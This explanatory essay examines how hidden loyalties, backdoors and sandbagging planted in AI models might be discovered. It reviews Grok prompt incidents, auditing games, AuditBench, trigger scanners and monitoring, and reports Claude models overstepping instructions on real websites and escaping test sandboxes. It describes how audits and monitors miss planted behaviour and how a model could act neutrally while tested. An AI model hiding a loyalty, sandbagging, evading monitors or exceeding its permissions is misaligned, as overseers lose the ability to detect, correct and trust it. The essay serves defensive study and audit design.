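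Banerjee expects people planting a loyalty to use AI systems that carry out research, and to instruct them in ordinary language. The record of that conversation could be the clearest evidence available. A loyalty meant to last would also have to be planted in successor models, which would require more changes to data or training and leave more records. These records are only as trustworthy as the people who control them. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states, and notes that senior executives can bypass monitoring. Tipton's position at the lottery association gave him a similar advantage.

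Researchers can record a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, and try to work out what they represent. A model with a hidden loyalty would need some way of representing its principal, and might give that principal's interests special weight. But a model trained on much of the internet also learns a great deal about presidents, billionaires and its own maker, so an internal representation of one of them doesn't prove loyalty by itself. Ericsson's engineers had an easier task because they could reconstruct the rogue program and run it.

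Usually, only the developer can examine more than a model's outputs. Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets outsiders study its internal activity, but they rarely publish all the training data or the records of who changed it. Most customers are therefore more like Crypto AG's customers than like Freund, who could compare the XZ package with a public repository. No customer sees enough conversations to notice a slight but consistent preference. In the lottery case, too, the pattern appeared only when somebody compared winners across several states.

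### Grok's instructions and its owner's views

Nobody has publicly proved that a deployed AI model had a hidden loyalty. Several of the closest incidents involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on his social network X.

In February 2025 an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, and told it to print all the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, the instructions included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

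Babuschkin added that the system was working as it should, because xAI left its prompts open. The discovery did come within about a week of Grok 3's release, but it depended on a user asking for the instructions and on Grok repeating them accurately. xAI promised to publish its prompts on a public website only after another incident three months later.

This instruction resembled a hidden loyalty because it favoured two named people without telling users. However, it was a line in the system prompt, and no public evidence shows that either man requested it. A few days earlier, users had shared answers from Grok with the claim that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure". A tester looking for favouritism would have had to explain both the favourable and the hostile answers.

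The second incident began at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody changed Grok's instructions. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had often commented on, in replies to people who had asked about baseball, video games or HBO. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about white genocide. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far too often.

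SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok about its obsession with "white genocide", it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI partly supported it nearly two days later, when it blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

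The change was deliberate and undisclosed, but nobody outside xAI has established whose interests it was meant to serve. The replies echoed Musk's opinions, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration and other subjects, which counts against a lasting loyalty to him.

In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requesting a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". A user who saw only the answer would not have known about the search.

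Willison read Grok's system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk's views. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran different searches and produced a long comparison. Another user had seen Grok look up its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction that answers must not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

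Kwon and colleagues say that a deployed model "systematically" consulted one person's views before answering some sensitive questions. Willison's examples support a weaker claim, and The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* also says "sometimes". If xAI's explanation is right, nobody planted the behaviour, so it was not a hidden loyalty, although it looked like one. A company that had planted a loyalty could offer the same explanation, much as a manufacturer can describe a planted backdoor as leftover debugging access. Only the training data and the records of changes, which xAI holds, could settle whether anyone planted the behaviour.

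### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accuses a former intern of tampering in June and July 2024 with code in an internal project to train a model. It dismissed the intern in August. The case became public only in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that the tampering had disrupted more than 8,000 specialised chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company confirmed the dismissal but called the claimed damage exaggerated. It said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. An anonymous account published a recording in which the intern supposedly confessed, and another account claimed it was fake.

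The company then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, in a Beijing court, according to Insurance Journal (2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance has not said publicly what first made it suspicious. The allegations describe sabotage, which makes a model worse, and nobody has alleged that the intern made a model serve anyone's interests. The case is still relevant because it shows how much a developer can keep to itself. Without the October posts, outsiders might never have learned that anyone had interfered with the training.

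### Misfires in plain view

Grok's South Africa replies most resemble the Athens and XZ cases. In all three, a change had effects that its author presumably did not want, and people who were not looking for wrongdoing noticed them. If Golbeck was right, the author meant the response to have a narrow trigger but accidentally made it very broad. Users noticed within hours because Grok was posting the replies in public. Far fewer people would have seen the same mistake in a model used privately by one company's staff.

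Outsiders also discovered the other two Grok incidents from output they could see, though not through a fault of that kind. In February a user asked to see the instructions, and in July Grok displayed its own search. The selection effect applies here too, because outsiders could hardly have reported a preference that appeared only in slightly kinder answers.

Two incidents from autumn 2026 again involved instructions. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on instructions that kept a chatbot from mentioning a subject awkward for its owner. A month later, *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) described Haiou, a package of files that altered the instructions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so that it advertised another company's service. The security company Check Point discovered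 the package. Promoting an outside party is close to what a hidden loyalty would do, but Haiou's promotion came from altered instructions, and users could see it was advertising.

A policy at Anthropic shows how little users might see if a model's behaviour changed quietly. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping developers who broke its terms of use. It wrote in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). For other restricted subjects, the user received a notice and an answer from a weaker model.

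Readers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company apologised and made the restriction visible. The restriction was not a hidden loyalty, because the company had disclosed it. However, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the launch announcement listed the other restrictions but not this one, so people who read only the announcement would not have known about it.

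Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that means 0.03% of requests, a tester would need to send about 10,000 randomly chosen requests to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Someone who worked on advanced AI would have encountered the restriction much more often, but could have blamed a weak answer on the model's limits or a badly worded question. Fable 5 had been public for less than a day when the passage attracted attention, so nobody knows whether users would eventually have discovered the restriction from the answers alone.

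## What audits of AI models find when something has been planted

Researchers can run an auditing game to find out how often people would notice a subtle change in a model's behaviour. One team plants a hidden objective in a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

An auditing game avoids the selection effect because the organisers know how many objectives they planted and can count those the auditors miss, including any that left no obvious trace. If they also give the auditors some clean models, they can count false alarms. The Rice University course did much the same for voting software. A game can't show how many real models contain a hidden loyalty, but it helps people judge how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

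### Games with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams examine a model with a secret motive. The model pursued high scores in training by means its developer had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes dozens of odd habits that followed from this motive, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. To win, a team had to identify the single motive behind these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did.

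That is a good result, but all the teams examined the same model, and its odd behaviour was easy to notice. For example, it kept putting chocolate in savoury recipes, which gave auditors something to investigate.

Access to training data also mattered. In earlier experiments with this game, some tools for examining a model's internal activity let the auditor win. Anthropic says the tools worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. An AI company's customers usually can't see that data.

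*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three were honest but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could question the models and use probes, which are simple detectors of patterns in a model's internal activity.

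The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, the same number it would have gotten by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

Two sandbaggers are too few to give a useful detection rate, because finding one of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The false alarms are more informative, because a blue team that normally accused 30% of honest models would accuse three out of three less than 3% of the time. But the red team had prepared these models to look suspicious, so the false alarm rate on ordinary clean models may well be lower. A red team that anticipates the auditors' methods can defeat many of those methods.

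Training worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After the blue team trained the two sandbaggers on a single correct answer from the test, both showed their full ability. Some honest models also improved with this training, so improvement did not reliably identify the sandbaggers. The method probably helps less against a hidden loyalty. A test question has a correct answer to train on, but an auditor who doesn't know the principal can't tell which answers need correcting.

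### AuditBench and other automated audits

Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a test once they know the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh each time. To test Claude 4, Anthropic developed an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

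AuditBench is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it seldom reveals when asked about it. Some flatter the user in almost every answer, while others show their planted behaviour only in particular situations. One of the behaviours is a hidden loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then submitted ten guesses. A second AI model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model, for a total of 896 runs per set of tools.

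| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations that another automated tester had held | 30.9% |
| A way of altering internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool had the target model continue a piece of ordinary text instead of answering as an assistant. A second AI wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time, and the agent read the continuations. When the agent had to write its own openings, the tool made almost no difference, and the agent never used it in two thirds of those runs.

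The researchers prepared four groups of models in different ways, and the agents' success rate varied widely between them. Averaged across the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

More information sometimes made the agents less successful. On the easiest group, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on half of the models they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The tool for making answers more honest was harmful overall because the models' answers often described faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on those.

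Agents also failed to recognise evidence they already had. One model had a planted habit of becoming much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described exactly this, but the agents took it for a tendency to please the user. Red Hat's engineers had made the same kind of mistake with XZ Utils.

Apart from the loyalty to Russia, the planted behaviour closest to a narrow loyalty was in a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Agents using ordinary chat rarely found this favouritism, and none of the white-box tools helped. With a tool that had the model write the user's messages, the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different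 companies.

In a shorter account of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues list the loyalty to Russia among the behaviours that ordinary questioning often fails to reveal at all. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that black-box audits rarely detected a narrow hidden loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom it served. Screening the training data caught much of the planted material but is not enough by itself.

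AuditBench may make an audit look more useful than it would be in practice. A run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and a company auditing a real model would not know which guess to believe. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report one in a clean model. The researchers also used 12 of the models, including two with the loyalty to Russia, to adjust their tools before the main test.

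### Microsoft's scanner for fixed triggers

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It looks for the trigger of a planted behaviour, and the person running it doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

The scanner relies on three signs. First, a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and testers can get it to reproduce fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger. Second, when the trigger appears in a message, the model's attention focuses on it almost regardless of the other words, and its possible answers vary much less. Third, an incomplete or slightly wrong trigger often works too, unlike a secret router password, which must be exact, so guessing part of the trigger may be enough to produce an effect. The scanner collects fragments from the model, scores them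 against these signs and ranks the likely triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on both clean and backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Including clean models is an advantage over AuditBench. Microsoft describes the scanner as effective, with a "low false-positive rate", but its announcement gives no figures for either claim.

The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who only uses a model through a website can't run it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that on a harder task, where triggered models wrote various kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one safeguard among several.

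A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 random pieces of text from the model to see whether the trigger would leak out. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because its tone wasn't obsessive. This experiment tested the idea behind the scanner's first step, so it doesn't give a success rate for the whole scanner.

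If one sample in 512 is typical, a tester would need to draw about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is related. A computer can do that quickly, but the tester would still have to recognise that an ordinary question about a children's book matters more than the other 1,499 samples. The researchers' scoring method ranked that question second of the 512, but the samples ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

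The scanner is best suited to finding narrow hidden loyalties with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed action, because a broad loyalty has no such phrase to reconstruct.

Another approach tries to detect when a planted behaviour becomes active, without first finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes tested on controlled models. When given one case in which the model was about to misbehave and one normal case, these probes rated the first as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. This result may not hold for other families of models. Such a probe also has to be running when the trigger arrives, so it is more useful for continuous monitoring than for an audit before release.

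### Turning internal activity into text

A newer tool gives auditors a rough way to read a model's internal activity. The tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two modified copies of the model being examined. The first copy takes a set of numbers from the original model's internal activity and describes them in ordinary language. The second attempts to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original model's internal activity.

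The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of the numbers from their mean).

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstruction missed 20–40% of the variation. An auditor can't assume that the missing part is unimportant.

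The tool has already helped explain a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The investigation followed the same steps as a successful backdoor discovery, from an odd output to its cause. The researchers could take the last step because they worked for the developer and had the training data.

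Anthropic also tested the tool in an auditing game, using the model with the chocolate recipes. This time the auditor was an AI agent without access to the training data that had planted the motive. The agent found the motive in only 12–15% of attempts with the tool, but without it the rate was less than 3%, even when the agent had other tools for examining internal activity.

Ten independent audits, each with a 13% chance of success, would have about a 75% chance of at least one success. But they would also produce a number of wrong theories, and outside a game there is no organiser who can say which theory is right.

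The descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they tend to be right about the general theme but less reliable about details. If a text is about a royal dynasty, the tool may wrongly describe it as mentioning a particular king. An auditor searching for hidden loyalties might reasonably believe a repeated hint that a model is thinking about a politician's interests, but should be much more careful about the politician's identity.

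Later work has reduced the number of false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether such tools could reveal knowledge that a model had not expressed, or detect when it was making something up without saying so. Every result improved early in the tool's training, but long training made some worse. A developer therefore can't assume that a tool with a better reconstruction score is also better for auditing.

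### What developers do before and after a release

Anthropic used the text tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. The audits found that models often seem to suspect they are being tested, even when they don't write it down, which is a problem for almost every test described here. In one test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was below 1%.

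Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check these figures against what a model believes. But the signs became less frequent when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, as one would expect if the tool was measuring the right thing. A model with a hidden loyalty that recognised an audit could behave neutrally until it was over, and its developer would not learn how it behaves with customers.

Auditors can also read a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

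This is one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, no longer aims for a full explanation of how a model works. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Anthropic now uses tools that turn a model's internal activity into text to help monitor models in use, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move from complete reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

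OpenAI monitors its models in stages when its own staff use them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on internal activity, then an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. The system targets models that misbehave or exceed their authority, so a slight preference in a hotel recommendation might not trigger any stage.

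These methods are all new. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood", and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### Would the results hold against an insider?

Researchers deliberately alter the models used in auditing games, most of which are small or medium-sized. A capable insider at a leading AI company would be working on a much larger model, with more time and a strong reason not to be caught. It is unclear whether the published detection rates overstate or understate the chance of finding what such an insider planted.

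There are good reasons to think these figures are too high. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models were changed in narrow, explicit ways, which can leave a small, readable trace in a model's internal activity. A loyalty planted among everything else a large model learns might be more spread out. The agents in AuditBench also knew there was something to find, whereas a company running a routine audit usually does not know whether there is.

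On the other hand, AuditBench's auditor was a small model with a limited budget. The strongest agents in December 2026 are far more capable, and a developer could run them for weeks and give them the training data and the records of who changed it, which the agents in AuditBench did not have. If agents mainly struggle to use evidence well, as the failures with the summaries suggest, better agents should narrow the gap. They would help less with a loyalty that never shows during the audit.

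The British game may be the better guide to someone who plants a behaviour deliberately, because Taylor and colleagues let their red team train the unwanted behaviour directly into the models. They regard this as representative of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and warn that such models may be harder to detect than ones that learned to sandbag by accident. Auditors had trouble even though the red team had only three or four people.

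That game also had a referee, who enforced the rules for both teams. None of the published detection rates accounts for an insider with a position like Eddie Tipton's at the lottery association. Such an insider may face no such restriction, and might even decide how long the auditors have and who reads their report.

A clean audit should therefore reassure people only a little. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model contains a hidden loyalty, and that the audit never accuses a clean model. If the audit detects 58% of loyalties, the best average in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance from 5% to about 2.2%. If it detects 22%, the average for the hardest group, the chance falls only to about 3.9%. If an insider ensures that the auditors examine a copy of the model without the loyalty, the detection rate is zero and the chance stays at 5%.

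## Making discovery in AI depend less on chance

Published audits miss many of the behaviours that researchers plant, so discovery may depend on people who notice something odd while they train or use a model. People who discovered backdoors in software often did so by noticing a fault that the planter had not intended. The argument from luck is that AI developers can't count on such side effects. People found most known backdoors through them, but a hidden loyalty may have few, so monitoring that waits for them is inadequate.

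### Testing the argument

The claim about known backdoors holds only if "side effects" is read broadly. Only two of the eight main cases, Athens and XZ Utils, came to light because the backdoor caused a fault its planters didn't want. A broad reading raises the count to five by including three more cases: FireEye noticed an intruder who had come in through the backdoor, the Iowa Lottery noticed a suspicious attempt to collect a prize, and Newag's trains stopped because the locks worked as designed. In the other three, a comparison of copies exposed the Linux change, former employees and a leaked history exposed Crypto AG, and Juniper has never explained why it reviewed its code.

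A hidden loyalty is less certain to have few side effects, because it is useless to its principal unless it eventually changes what the model does. People have more chances to notice a loyalty that often changes the model's behavior, and a clumsy change can be obvious, as it was in Grok's replies about South Africa. No case has been confirmed in a deployed model, so the evidence comes from small experiments.

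Even if both claims are right, the conclusion holds only for monitoring a model's behavior. A company can also record who changed the data, the instructions or the weights, which may expose whoever tampered with it even if the model never misbehaves. The nightly check on Linux, for example, caught two lines of code that apparently nobody had used. The argument therefore supports keeping and checking such records, but it doesn't justify giving up on watching for faults, which users do anyway at no cost to the developer.

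### How quickly one developer noticed odd behaviour

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives some idea of how quickly a leading developer notices anomalies, though it did not concern hidden loyalties. It described Claude models exceeding their instructions on real websites, for example by submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

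Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. Anthropic may have noticed it earlier.

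More is known about how Anthropic found several incidents that were more serious, in which Claude gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The company started looking for such incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and the next day identified three incidents, which involved six test runs. The earliest dated from April.

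That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did, but it missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the company found no other incidents as serious as the four it knew of.

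Anthropic found the April incident after about three months and the January one after about seven, and both times something outside the company prompted the discovery. The evidence was already in Anthropic's records, just as the evidence in the Athens case was already in the switches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. For illustration, a random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July (1 − 0.9⁶).

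A hidden loyalty could well take longer to notice, because a biased recommendation may look reasonable, while a transcript of Claude breaking into a real company's server would alarm anyone who read it. But these tests were a known gap in Anthropic's monitoring, so the delays probably overstate how long it would take to notice similar behaviour elsewhere in the company. Anthropic has since added an automated detector that stops a test and alerts a person if the model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access.

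### Banerjee's case for optimism

Banerjee argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. A hidden loyalty has a human planter and a principal, and Banerjee gives five reasons why this should help defenders.

Knowing how a loyalty was planted may help defenders detect it. They could use the same method on a test model, study how it differs from a clean one, and look for those differences in other models. Banerjee says only that this is possible. In AuditBench, the agents' success rate depended heavily on how researchers had prepared the models, so differences found with one method may not help detect loyalties planted with another. Banerjee adds that planters will want to check whether the loyalty works, which requires it to be detectable somehow. But planters know what to look for, as whoever altered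 Juniper's constant presumably did.

If planters use AI systems to do the research, as Banerjee expects, companies can log the planters' instructions, which are easier to monitor than the work of a highly capable AI. Logging is a good safeguard against an ordinary employee if somebody reads the logs and recognises a suspicious request, but it is much weaker against an executive, or a security director like Eddie Tipton, who controls the monitoring.

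A third safeguard is to have models from different companies check each other's work. If Claude had a hidden loyalty that Gemini and GPT did not share, the other two might notice the discrepancy. If each of the three had an independent 1% chance of being loyal to the same principal, all three would share that loyalty in only one case in a million (0.01³).

The chances are not independent if one actor can influence all three companies. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argue that the executive branch of the US government has that kind of influence, though they don't allege that any official has had a loyalty planted. The executive branch controls export licences for chips, can bring antitrust cases and is a large customer. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.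 If there were a one in a thousand chance of a government getting all three companies to favour it, a shared loyalty would be about a thousand times more likely than if the chances were independent. Banerjee also thinks that one company will probably pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable company to check its models.

Banerjee also argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once, because a company can dismiss a guilty researcher and retrain the model. That depends on identifying the attacker. In the eight main cases, only Tipton was convicted of planting a backdoor. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the Linux change or Jia Tan, and the Athens investigation ended without a trial. An AI company with good records of who changed what would have a better chance of identifying an attacker. Banerjee concedes that states are harder to deter,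 since they can try again through somebody else. If the culprit runs the company, it is unclear who would dismiss them.

Finally, the list of likely principals is short. Banerjee names about 25 high-priority candidates, who are senior officials in hostile states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and heads of AI companies. Auditors can test for each, but that may not be enough, since black-box audits rarely detected a narrow loyalty even when the auditors knew the principal. The list is also meant for catastrophic threats, such as a coup, so it would leave out a company that only wanted a chatbot to recommend its hotels.

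These objections weaken Banerjee's five reasons to different degrees. Logging instructions and testing for named principals are useful now, but neither is reliable alone. Cross-checking depends on how the industry develops, and a detectable signature is still only a possibility. Banerjee is not confident that companies already have the monitoring, logging and security that the optimistic case requires.

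### Safeguards in 2026

The table lists the main published safeguards by the part of the discovery chain they support.

| What the safeguard helps with | Safeguard | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a trace | Records of changes to data, weights and access | Partly company practice. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights |
| Keeping the trace | Preserving transcripts and logs | Company practice |
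| Noticing it | Automated review of conversations and of AI agents' actions | Company practice |
| Pursuing it | Stricter rules for dismissing warnings | Anthropic is introducing them for training tasks |
| Recognising what it is | Blind tests with planted cases | Research practice |
| Checking the developer's own work | Outside auditors | Some by agreement with companies. An independent public evaluator is only a proposal |
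| Bringing in tips | Whistleblower protection | Law in California, with narrow coverage |
| Warning others | Duties to report incidents | Law in California and the EU, for serious incidents |

### Records and evidence

Banerjee has proposed regular integrity checks on stored models, a permanent record of how each model was approved for use, and sign-off by several independent teams. These measures would create evidence if someone planted a loyalty, even if the model then behaved normally for years. Requiring sign-off from several teams would also force a dishonest person to deceive or recruit others.

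Anthropic already does some of this. It reports that it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and that automated tools review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including by insiders. Each company chooses its own methods, and outsiders can't use the published description to verify a particular model.

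Records need to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. Anthropic could investigate the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. Under the 90-day retention period that Mandiant found to be common for logs, they would have been deleted by early May. Vodafone's lost access logs in Athens might have helped investigators identify the intruders. Keeping everything also carries risks, because conversations can contain users' private information and a larger archive is a more attractive target for thieves.

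Even when a company keeps records, outsiders may not be able to see them. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Anthropic that it had not released the logs of the July incidents and had not fully answered most questions. A company can have good reasons to withhold such logs, for example if they describe weaknesses in someone else's systems. Letting an independent investigator see them in confidence is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic has agreed to such an arrangement with METR.

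### Noticing and pursuing anomalies

Anthropic now has Claude assess the safety of its own conversations after each reply. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested this on Claude Fable 5 in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the figures don't show how much harmful use both missed.

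Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. A person who spent 15 minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, or more than 60 full-time work weeks. Claude therefore also gives each conversation a priority score, so that reviewers can start with the most serious.

This system looks for users who misuse Claude. It would be a poor safeguard against a hidden loyalty in Claude itself because it relies on Claude's own judgement, much as administrators in Athens relied on the compromised switch to list its programs.

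Fewer of the published measures are meant to make people pursue what they notice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, as false alarms. Some of these environments therefore stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

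Such a rule would make it harder to set a small anomaly aside, as Freund did with his first valgrind warning, but the reviewer could still reach the wrong explanation. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the training environments in use because of problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Someone reviewing so many ordinary faults could easily mistake a deliberate change for another ordinary fault.

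### Planted test cases

A company could test its reviewers blind, as auditing games do, by planting harmless examples among their ordinary cases. The share the reviewers found would show whether they were missing one case in ten or nine in ten.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers found 16 of 20 planted cases, the measured rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they found 160 of 200, the range would narrow to about 74–85%. The result also applies only to cases like the planted ones, and a loyalty nobody has thought of may be harder to find.

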